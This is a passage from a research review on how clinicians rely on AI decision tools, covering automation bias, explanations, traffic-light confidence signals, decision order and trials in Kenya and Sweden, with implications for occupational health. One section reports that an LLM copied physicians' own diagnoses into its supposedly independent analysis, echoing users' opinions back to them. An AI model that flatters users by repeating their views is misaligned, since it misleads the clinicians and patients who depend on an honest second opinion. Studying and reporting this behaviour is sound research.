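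More recent evidence suggests that an AI label can reduce the influence of advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians about written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians judged each case before and after seeing further evidence, presented either as an AI prediction or as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The two were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

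This experiment compared AI with a dipstick rather than a colleague's advice, and the physicians had used dipsticks for years, so the difference may reflect familiarity more than a dislike of AI. Despite their scepticism, the physicians prescribed more antibiotics because they treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative when they were not. Still, both experiments are evidence against the idea that clinicians are especially prone to accept advice because it comes from a computer.

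If the objection is right, practitioners should check a tool's claims about a worker much as they would check a specialist's letter, and a warning about AI alone would leave out mistaken advice from specialists. But the source could still matter even if clinicians accept errors from both equally often. A tool with a systematic error repeats it for every similar worker in every service that uses it, so the error reaches far more people than a cardiologist's mistake in a few letters.

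### When outcomes contradict the tool

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether clinicians notice a tool's errors when they see what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

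The AI's labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
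|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

Following the labels at first was reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the patients, but it limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The rating of 69.5 is close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have reported that share and forgotten that some patients would have recovered anyway.

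The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they had evidence that the drug did nothing. The average physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered. Roughly 8 of the 11 who got the drug recovered, a similar proportion, but physicians still rated the drug at 47 for these patients.

The wrong labels would have harmed patients differently in the two experiments. In the first, the average physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 "less sensitive" patients, and six or seven more of them would have recovered if they had received it. In the second, patients took a useless drug, which might have replaced a better treatment if the disease had been real.

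Vinas and colleagues did not show any group the same labels from a human source. The same pattern appeared in their earlier study with members of the public, which did not describe the labels as the work of an AI. This again suggests that wrong information can mislead people whatever its source. The physicians were also not told how the AI had been developed or tested, and may have assumed that it was already validated. A label marked "experimental" might have made them examine the recoveries more closely.

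The same problem could arise in occupational health. Suppose a tool marks some workers with back pain as unlikely to benefit from a workplace programme. Staff refer few of them, so they see few of them succeed, and the tool seems right. To check this, the service would have to compare recovery rates between marked and unmarked workers, separately for those it referred and those it did not. Even then, it would need to allow for staff having referred the most promising workers.

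### Experience, time pressure and confidence

Experience with the task seems to give some protection. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports it, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
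| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group also did slightly better than the others when the AI's suggestion was right, so they were not just ignoring it. They still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The 27 radiologists were split into three groups, so one or two individuals could have shifted the figures noticeably.

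Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands. By that estimate, someone with more than 15 years of experience would rely on it about 0.18 less than someone with under five, though only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band. Rosbach and colleagues note that relying less on a tool also means making less use of its correct advice.

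In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, each physician received wrong advice on two cases. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both, compared with 42% of the internal and emergency medicine physicians. Gaube and colleagues call these physicians susceptible. Another 28% of the radiologists got both cases right. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of a mistake on each case, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% both right, which is close to the actual result. There is therefore little sign of a distinct group of susceptible radiologists whom a service could identify and retrain. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted who would follow wrong advice.

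Experience with a tool may have the opposite effect from experience with the task. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, drawing on the review by Goddard and colleagues, reports that growing familiarity with a technology can lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts and accept inaccurate information. An occupational nurse who has done hearing tests for 20 years and used a dependable hearing tool for five has both kinds of experience, and nobody can yet say which would matter more. General medical experience may not help at all when it isn't relevant to the case. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had more than ten years of experience on average, but they did no better than the public had at seeing through the labels of an invented disease.

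Evidence that time pressure makes clinicians follow wrong advice is limited. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The rate of harmful reversals was 19 in 280 each with and without the countdown. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under pressure and 19.4 without it, but they varied so much that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in two sets of 19. The better evidence for an effect is that reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier studies outside medicine, with conflicting results on whether pressure increases or reduces reliance. The Pakistani physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, longer than many real appointments, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

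A countdown on one image also differs from the end of a long clinic. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. In the emergency department trial that Yesil summarised, doctors opened the tool less and less as their shifts went on. Both can be true, because a tired doctor probably does whatever takes the least effort, which means skipping a tool that has to be opened but accepting an answer that is already on the screen.

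In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their AI-aided estimates relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence in the aided estimate may increase dependence on the AI. Relying on the AI could just as well increase confidence, because experts who have just agreed with it have a reason to feel confident.

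Physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were less sure of their diagnosis when it was wrong, even though many had followed the advice. Doubt may therefore be more useful to a practitioner than confidence, and a practitioner who accepts a recommendation but feels uneasy about it should probably look for more information before signing the report.

Clinicians' stated opinions of AI in general predict much less. The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views on how reliable this AI was had a significant effect on whom they treated. An occupational health service would therefore learn little about how often its staff accept a tool's mistakes by surveying their trust in AI.

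### A test for occupational health

None of these experiments used an occupational health decision. The Dutch vignette study nearly had the right design, but it had no real outcomes to check the prognoses against. Researchers could repeat it with the files of real claimants whose ability to work a year later is on record, and include some for whom the model was wrong.

They could divide the physicians at random into three groups. One would see the model's predictions, another would see the same predictions presented as an experienced colleague's opinion, and the third would judge each file twice without any advice. The third group would show how often insurance physicians change a correct prognosis without outside influence, which the pathology experiment could not show. Comparing the other two groups would test Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection. The study would need far more than the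 original 174 judgements, because only cases where the physician starts out right and the model is wrong can reveal a harmful reversal.

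## Which ways of presenting advice help clinicians tell good from bad?

Suppliers can design a tool to explain its advice, show how likely the advice is to be right, or withhold it until the clinician has made a decision. Any of these changes can make clinicians more sceptical or more trusting, but it is much harder to make them sceptical of wrong advice only. Most experiments do not report results for right and wrong advice separately. Showing how likely the advice is to be right looks the most promising so far, but the main evidence for it is a single trial. None of the experiments in this section involved occupational health decisions.

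### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think when making a decision. Hospitals use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps for AI advice in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave them advice that was correct for three-quarters of the meals.

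Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. It combines the three forcing steps because they gave similar results. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with an explanation and a forcing step |
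|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

A step that forced people to think raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. A supplier that reports only the 19-point gain leaves out the loss. With the same gain and loss, a forcing step would reduce correct answers overall for any tool that is wrong less than about one time in five. However, the 5-point loss may be due to chance, and missing one dangerous error can matter more than losing several correct answers.

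Even with a forcing step, participants did much worse than people who had no AI on cases where the AI was wrong. Participants who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse on these cases, so a favourable user survey is a poor reason to choose a design.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared giving physicians AI advice before and after they answered. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, and could then revise their answers. The system could also show both groups a summary that compared the physician's reasoning with the AI's and criticised each. Graders who did not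 know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps.

| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who answered first, before seeing the AI's analysis | 146 | 75% |
| The same physicians afterwards | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The AI scored 12 points higher than physicians without it, so any arrangement that made them rely on it more would probably have helped. With a worse tool, seeing the AI first could have lowered their scores, so this result may not count against deciding first in general.

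Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found only one on the order in which advice is presented. In that study, too, clinicians did better when the AI's advice came first.

Everett and colleagues did not plant any wrong advice, so their trial provides little evidence about how well physicians caught mistakes. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. As in the pathology experiment, some of the changes may have come just from looking at the case again.

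The trial also found a problem specific to LLMs, as the AI appeared to copy diagnoses from the physicians it was supposed to check. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48%. When the AI had not seen any answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group in only 3% of cases. An occupational health nurse who types "I think he can go back in four weeks, do you agree?" may likewise get an answer that repeats her own opinion.

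Deciding first also does little for a clinician who makes the same mistake as the tool. A brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may check an AI's output less carefully when it confirms what they already suspect. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes something similar among trainee radiologists, who read mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes kept their original rating but changed how confident they were in it. They said this was mostly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, which suggests that it had reassured them without making them look harder at the image.

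### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation should help clinicians spot faulty reasoning in a tool's advice, but only if they examine it each time, which takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people instead treat explanations as a sign that the AI is generally competent. If so, explanations make both right and wrong advice more persuasive, which would fit Khanna and colleagues' results with medical students.

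In Jackson and colleagues' review, 13 studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful, and two of these also found an improvement overall. One of those two, a chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024), found that explanations about the particular patient's image worked better than explanations of how the model worked in general, but also did more damage when the AI was wrong.

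The results of the other studies in the review are just as mixed. Carmichael and colleagues (2024) found that explanations increased specialist optometrists' trust in an AI and made their diagnoses worse. Gomez and colleagues (2024) found that explanations improved accuracy in remote checks for strep throat, although clinicians trusted the AI less. Both of Gomez's results would be expected if the explanations had exposed bad advice, but trust may have fallen for other reasons.

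Clinicians can agree with much of the wrong advice they receive, even when it comes with several explanations. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians in Pavia each reviewed ten COVID-19 cases. Each case came with a prediction of whether the patient needed hospital care and three kinds of explanation for it. Half of the predictions were wrong, but the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions on average. This means they agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones, even if they agreed with every correct one.

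This does not prove that the explanations caused the problem, because no group saw the predictions without them. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have built their trust. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, so some "wrong" predictions may have been reasonable.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which reports experiments outside medicine, suggests that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the effort of doing the task themselves. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice when the task was hard to do alone. People accepted more wrong advice when the explanation was harder to understand, and less when they could earn a bonus for correct answers.

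For example, a tool predicts that a warehouse worker with back pain will be off for three months, and a bar chart shows that his age and past absences raised the estimate. The physician can see which facts the tool used, but the chart would look much the same if the prediction were wrong, so checking the prediction is as hard as making one.

Suppose an LLM reads 300 pages of medical records and reports that a train driver had a seizure in 2023, with a link to the page. The physician can check that page in a minute, whereas reading all the records would take hours. If the page describes his brother's seizure, the physician will see the mistake immediately. But the link doesn't help if the LLM has overlooked a seizure on another page. Links like this mainly prevent commission errors, so a physician who needs to be sure that a driver has had no seizures still has to search the records.

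### Showing how likely the advice is to be right

A confidence signal can vary from case to case, so in principle it can show clinicians which cases to check more carefully. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of such signals. In one, by Knoery and colleagues (2019), clinicians read heart tracings better when shown how certain the computer was, but their performance fell when the indicated certainty was high, possibly because they stopped checking. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw a warning with the AI's confidence whenever it was low did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

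Qazi and colleagues tested a more elaborate signal in their 2026 trial of behavioural nudges, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The design was similar to their first trial's, with six written cases and physicians trained in AI. This time, all 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of the six cases. One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, together with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

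According to the trial's registration, three LLMs, including GPT-5.1 itself, each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The colour depended on the average:

| Colour | Average confidence of the three LLMs |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

With an invented test accuracy of 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red light.

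Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be large or barely noticeable. The score is an average over all six cases, so it does not show separately how the nudge affected the use of good and flawed advice. If the nudge made no difference to the three cases with good advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. If red or orange lights discouraged physicians from following some good advice, the gain on the flawed cases must have been larger. The trial also cannot show which part of the nudge worked, because the same group received both parts.

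The accuracy figure alone could have misled the trial's participants, because ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests is presumably well above 50%, but only half of the recommendations in the trial were right. An occupational health service would have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a high score on medical exam questions does not show how often a tool is right about when scaffolders can go back to work.

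The test was also easier for the traffic light than real use would be. The researchers altered recommendations that ChatGPT might otherwise have got right, so other LLMs had a good chance of spotting the errors. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and approve the wrong answer. The colours also assume that an LLM's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. If the models routinely reported 95% confidence, nearly every light would be orange.

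In an invented example, a tool gives a physician 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Without a signal, she notices five of the mistakes. With a signal, she examines every red case closely enough to find any mistake but stops checking the rest, so she misses every mistake that the signal fails to mark red.

| | Wrong recommendations with a red light | Mistakes she misses |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | 5 |
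| Good signal | 8 of 10 | 2 |
| Poor signal | 4 of 10 | 6 |

The poor signal still contains some information, so it would have helped her if she had checked the other cases as carefully as before. She is worse off with it because it makes her stop checking them. False red lights also take up her time and may lead her to reject good advice.

### What researchers have and have not tested

Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 health professionals, published up to May 2025, so their review does not cover the trials by Everett's and Qazi's groups. Some factors have had far more attention than others:

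| Factor | Studies | Effect on performance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's expertise | 34 | Less expert clinicians gained more in 6 studies, experts in 2, and both about equally in 9 |
| Explanations | 19 | Better in 5, no effect in 6, worse in 2 |
| Whether the advice was right | 13 | Wrong advice lowered performance in 9 of 10 |
| Attitudes to AI beforehand | 11 | Not measured |
| Certainty signals | 2 | Mixed |
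| Order | 1 | Better when the advice came first |

These counts give a small experiment the same weight as a large one, and "no effect" can mean the study was too small to detect one. Jackson and colleagues think much of the conflict arises because studies have tried to increase trust in general. More trust helps clinicians who are less accurate than the tool and harms those who are more accurate. This would explain why explanations help in some studies and do harm in others.

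Teaching clinicians about AI does not look like an easy alternative. In one study, education made no difference to their trust. Two others looked at whether knowing more about AI improved decisions; one found no effect and the other found worse performance.

Thirty-six of the 45 studies were about diagnosis and 29 used images or video, so their findings may not apply to forecasts of return to work. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time. None gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using the advice. This is surprising because deciding when to trust a tool takes judgement, and Kahneman and Klein considered prompt feedback essential for developing good judgement.

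### What an occupational health service could ask a supplier to change

A service could ask its supplier to hide the tool's output until the practitioner has recorded a forecast, at least for decisions such as fitness for work. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first spent about a minute longer on each case, though this difference could be due to chance. Requiring this step for every hearing-test alert would be excessive. If the tool saved both forecasts, the service could compare their accuracy without extra work. An LLM should not receive the practitioner's opinion until it has produced its own answer, because telling it to ignore that opinion is not enough.

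Explanations should make checking quicker. Every statement about a worker's health or job could link to its source document, and the tool could list missing information, such as a description of the lifting involved. The supplier could also display the prediction separately from any recommended action. In a study by Adam and colleagues (2022), included in Jackson and colleagues' review, clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it gave instructions than when it gave neutral information. The instruction "refer to a physician" will therefore probably get more agreement than the prediction "high risk of long absence", and may well do so even when the tool is wrong.

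If the tool marks its recommendations with traffic-light colours, the supplier should say how often recommendations of each colour were wrong. Those figures should come from mistakes the tool made by itself, in cases like the service's own. A practitioner who knows that 1 in 15 green recommendations is wrong can decide whether that is good enough for a desk worker's phased return or a crane driver's medical.

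The service could also ask for a regular report of cases where practitioners disagreed with the tool, with the outcome where known. No study in the review tested such reports, so the service should start with a trial. Half of the practitioners could receive the report for a few months, and then all of them could judge the same set of old cases with known outcomes, including some that the tool got wrong. The service should count separately how often each group followed right advice and how often it rejected wrong advice.

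## Do clinicians and patients do better with a tool than without one?

Clinicians usually make better decisions with a tool than without one, but in experiments they often do worse than the tool alone. It is less clear whether their patients benefit. In a large Kenyan trial, an LLM improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded but did not clearly reduce failed treatments. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening had more encouraging results. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside occupational health.

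### Three comparisons

In an earlier invented example, a tool was correct for 70 of 100 claimants and a physician for 65. Where they disagreed, the tool was correct for 20 claimants and the physician for 15. Suppose the physician now sees the tool's answers before deciding. She switches to the tool's answer for 6 of the 20 claimants where it is correct, and for 3 of the 15 where she was correct. She then makes 65 + 6 − 3 = 68 correct decisions.

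| Physician with the tool, compared with | Correct decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 68 against 65 | Gain of 3 |
| Tool alone | 68 against 70 | Loss of 2 |
| The better of the two | 68 against 70 | Loss of 2 |

The last two rows are the same only because this tool is right more often than this physician. A more experienced colleague might be right about 75 claimants alone and 72 with the tool. With the tool, she would be right about 2 more claimants than the tool alone, but 3 fewer than she would be without it.

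A supplier that says its tool "improves decisions" usually means the first comparison. That comparison matters for fitness for work, where someone has to examine the worker and understand the job whatever the tool recommends. The third comparison matters for tasks that a service could hand over completely to a tool, such as sorting referrals. If a nurse checks every answer from a sorting tool and this makes the results less accurate, the service is paying for checks that do harm.

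### What the meta-analyses found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants ranged from doctors to paid online workers, and every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

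People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it. But people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both:

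| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. This seems plausible, but the choice of comparison also matters. In the table, the AI added 14 points to people's accuracy on hotel reviews and only 9 on birds. A service that has to keep a person in charge would therefore gain more from the tool on hotel reviews, even though the person makes the tool's results worse on that task.

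Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the tool is also slightly biased against the combination. If the person and the tool each have a true accuracy of 70%, one of them will probably score a little higher by luck, and a combination with the same true accuracy will seem worse. This could explain some of the average loss, but probably not a loss as large as 0.54.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes LLMs. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint, reports that people working with AI had a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever of the two did better alone. This loss is larger than the earlier one, but that does not prove that newer AI works less well with people, because the confidence intervals of the two losses overlap and a more capable AI is harder for the combination to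 beat.

AI agents found the studies and extracted the results for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The exact figures therefore need some caution, but the earlier analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. People and AI together also tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task, although this finding was exploratory.

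In health care, Hindustan Times reports an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the combinations did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. The analysis is almost certainly a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, which *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also summarises. According to that summary, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI reviewed the case in turn. This fits the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did slightly better.

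The seven points come from an opinion piece that gives no confidence interval, so they are only a rough guide. An average like this can also hide large differences between tasks.

### Physicians with LLM advice

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians change a decision they have already made. Fifty US physicians saw a heart tracing and a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt tired and breathless after a walk. They answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment, and could use any source except an LLM. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4 or could ask it questions themselves, and could then change their answer.

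The researchers also tested whether AI advice would increase bias, so the patient was a white man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the other half. The physicians' average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, so both groups improved by about the same amount.

Many of the gains came from the first question. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% of the physicians chose this at first. Most (62%) wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week.

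These physicians seem to have changed their minds much more readily than the Dutch insurance physicians, who mostly kept their prognosis when it differed from the model's. But the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The physicians also knew that a researcher was watching.

The biggest limitation is that the study used only one case, and GPT-4 gave good advice on it. When Goh and colleagues repeated the first question in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. A physician who received that answer would probably have kept the mistake most participants made at first, and felt surer of it.

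Two other trials by the same group had a comparison group without GPT-4, and their results differed. In the first, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases, and access to GPT-4 made little difference to their scores. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

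The other trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians what to do next for patients in five written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They did no better than GPT-4 alone.

A physician can also gain a lot from a tool and still perform much worse than the tool does alone. In the preprint *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 Chinese physicians to write treatment plans for difficult cases. They scored the plans from 0 to 100 against requirements set by 20 senior specialists.

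| Source of the plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without help | 53 |
| Physicians with reference material | 61 |
| Physicians with the AI tool | 66 |
| AI tool alone | About 19 points above physicians with the tool |

The tool and the reference material drew on the same knowledge base, so well over half of the 13-point gain came with the reference material alone. An occupational health service should ask whether a tool helps more than a good searchable guideline.

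The scores measured how many of the requirements each plan mentioned, so a physician who took an obvious precaution for granted lost points for not writing it down. The tool's plans were shorter than the physicians', however, so length does not explain its higher scores. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, a company involved in developing the tool. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

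### Primary care in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi and measured what happened to the patients. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The system ran on GPT-4o, read each officer's notes during the consultation, and showed a green, yellow or red light with its advice.

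This was a cluster-randomised trial, which means the researchers randomly assigned whole groups of patients, in this case everyone a particular officer saw. They gave the LLM to 52 officers, and another 51 used the same record system without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

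| | With the LLM | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for failure with the LLM was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the odds could have been from 45% lower to 8% higher than without it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the LLM prevented about 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more.

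The adjusted result favours the LLM even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. Because the researchers randomised officers, some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other. The clinic in Zimmerman, for example, provided 23% of the patients in the LLM group and 9% of those in the other group. If failures were more common in clinics like that, the raw rates would make the LLM look worse than it was. Adjusting for this is standard practice, but the result is less convincing because it changes direction after adjustment.

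The officers' records improved with the LLM. In the 2,000 consultations that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the LLM (1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into their notes, so better records do not necessarily mean that patients received better care. There was no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly.

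The officers' response to red lights may explain part of the disappointing result. The experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the LLM's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was clinically unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike the emergency doctors in Seoul, who were mostly right to dismiss their alerts, these officers often ignored good advice, at least in part.

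### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial used AI more narrowly, to support radiologists in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist still read every examination, but the total amount of reading fell by 44%.

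*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
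|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do. It did not establish a reduction, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. Lund University's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases" is therefore too strong.

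The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths.

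The result is still reassuring about omission errors. Radiologists in MASAI probably overlooked some cancers because the AI had not marked them, but the interval cancers include such misses and showed no sign of an overall increase.

A service that asks two physicians to read quarry workers' chest X-rays could try a similar arrangement. The arrangement would need its own trial, because a tool that sorts mammograms well may not sort chest X-rays well, and the service might have too few cases of pneumoconiosis to notice a problem.

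### Why better decisions may not become better outcomes

Good advice helps a patient only if the clinician follows it, the patient can get the treatment and the treatment improves the outcome. In Kenya, about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the LLM, so even perfect advice could have prevented failure in only about 2 in 100. The clinics also audited their staff regularly, which probably left less room for improvement. Some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear.

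In occupational health, the employer also has to act on the advice. As an invented example, suppose a tool makes a better suggestion than the practitioner for 100 of every 1,000 workers on sick leave. The practitioner adopts 50 of these suggestions, and employers carry out 30 of those. As a result, ten workers return within three months who otherwise would not have. If 80% of workers usually return in that time, the tool raises the figure to 81%.

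Ten extra returns to work per 1,000 workers could easily be worth the cost of the software. But a trial would need about 25,000 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many of them shared the same practitioner. A trial with 500 in each group would probably find no significant effect, and some readers would conclude that the tool was useless.

Agweyu and colleagues had the same difficulty. They planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from software that officers were free to ignore. Detecting a modest change in rare events such as hospital admissions or deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

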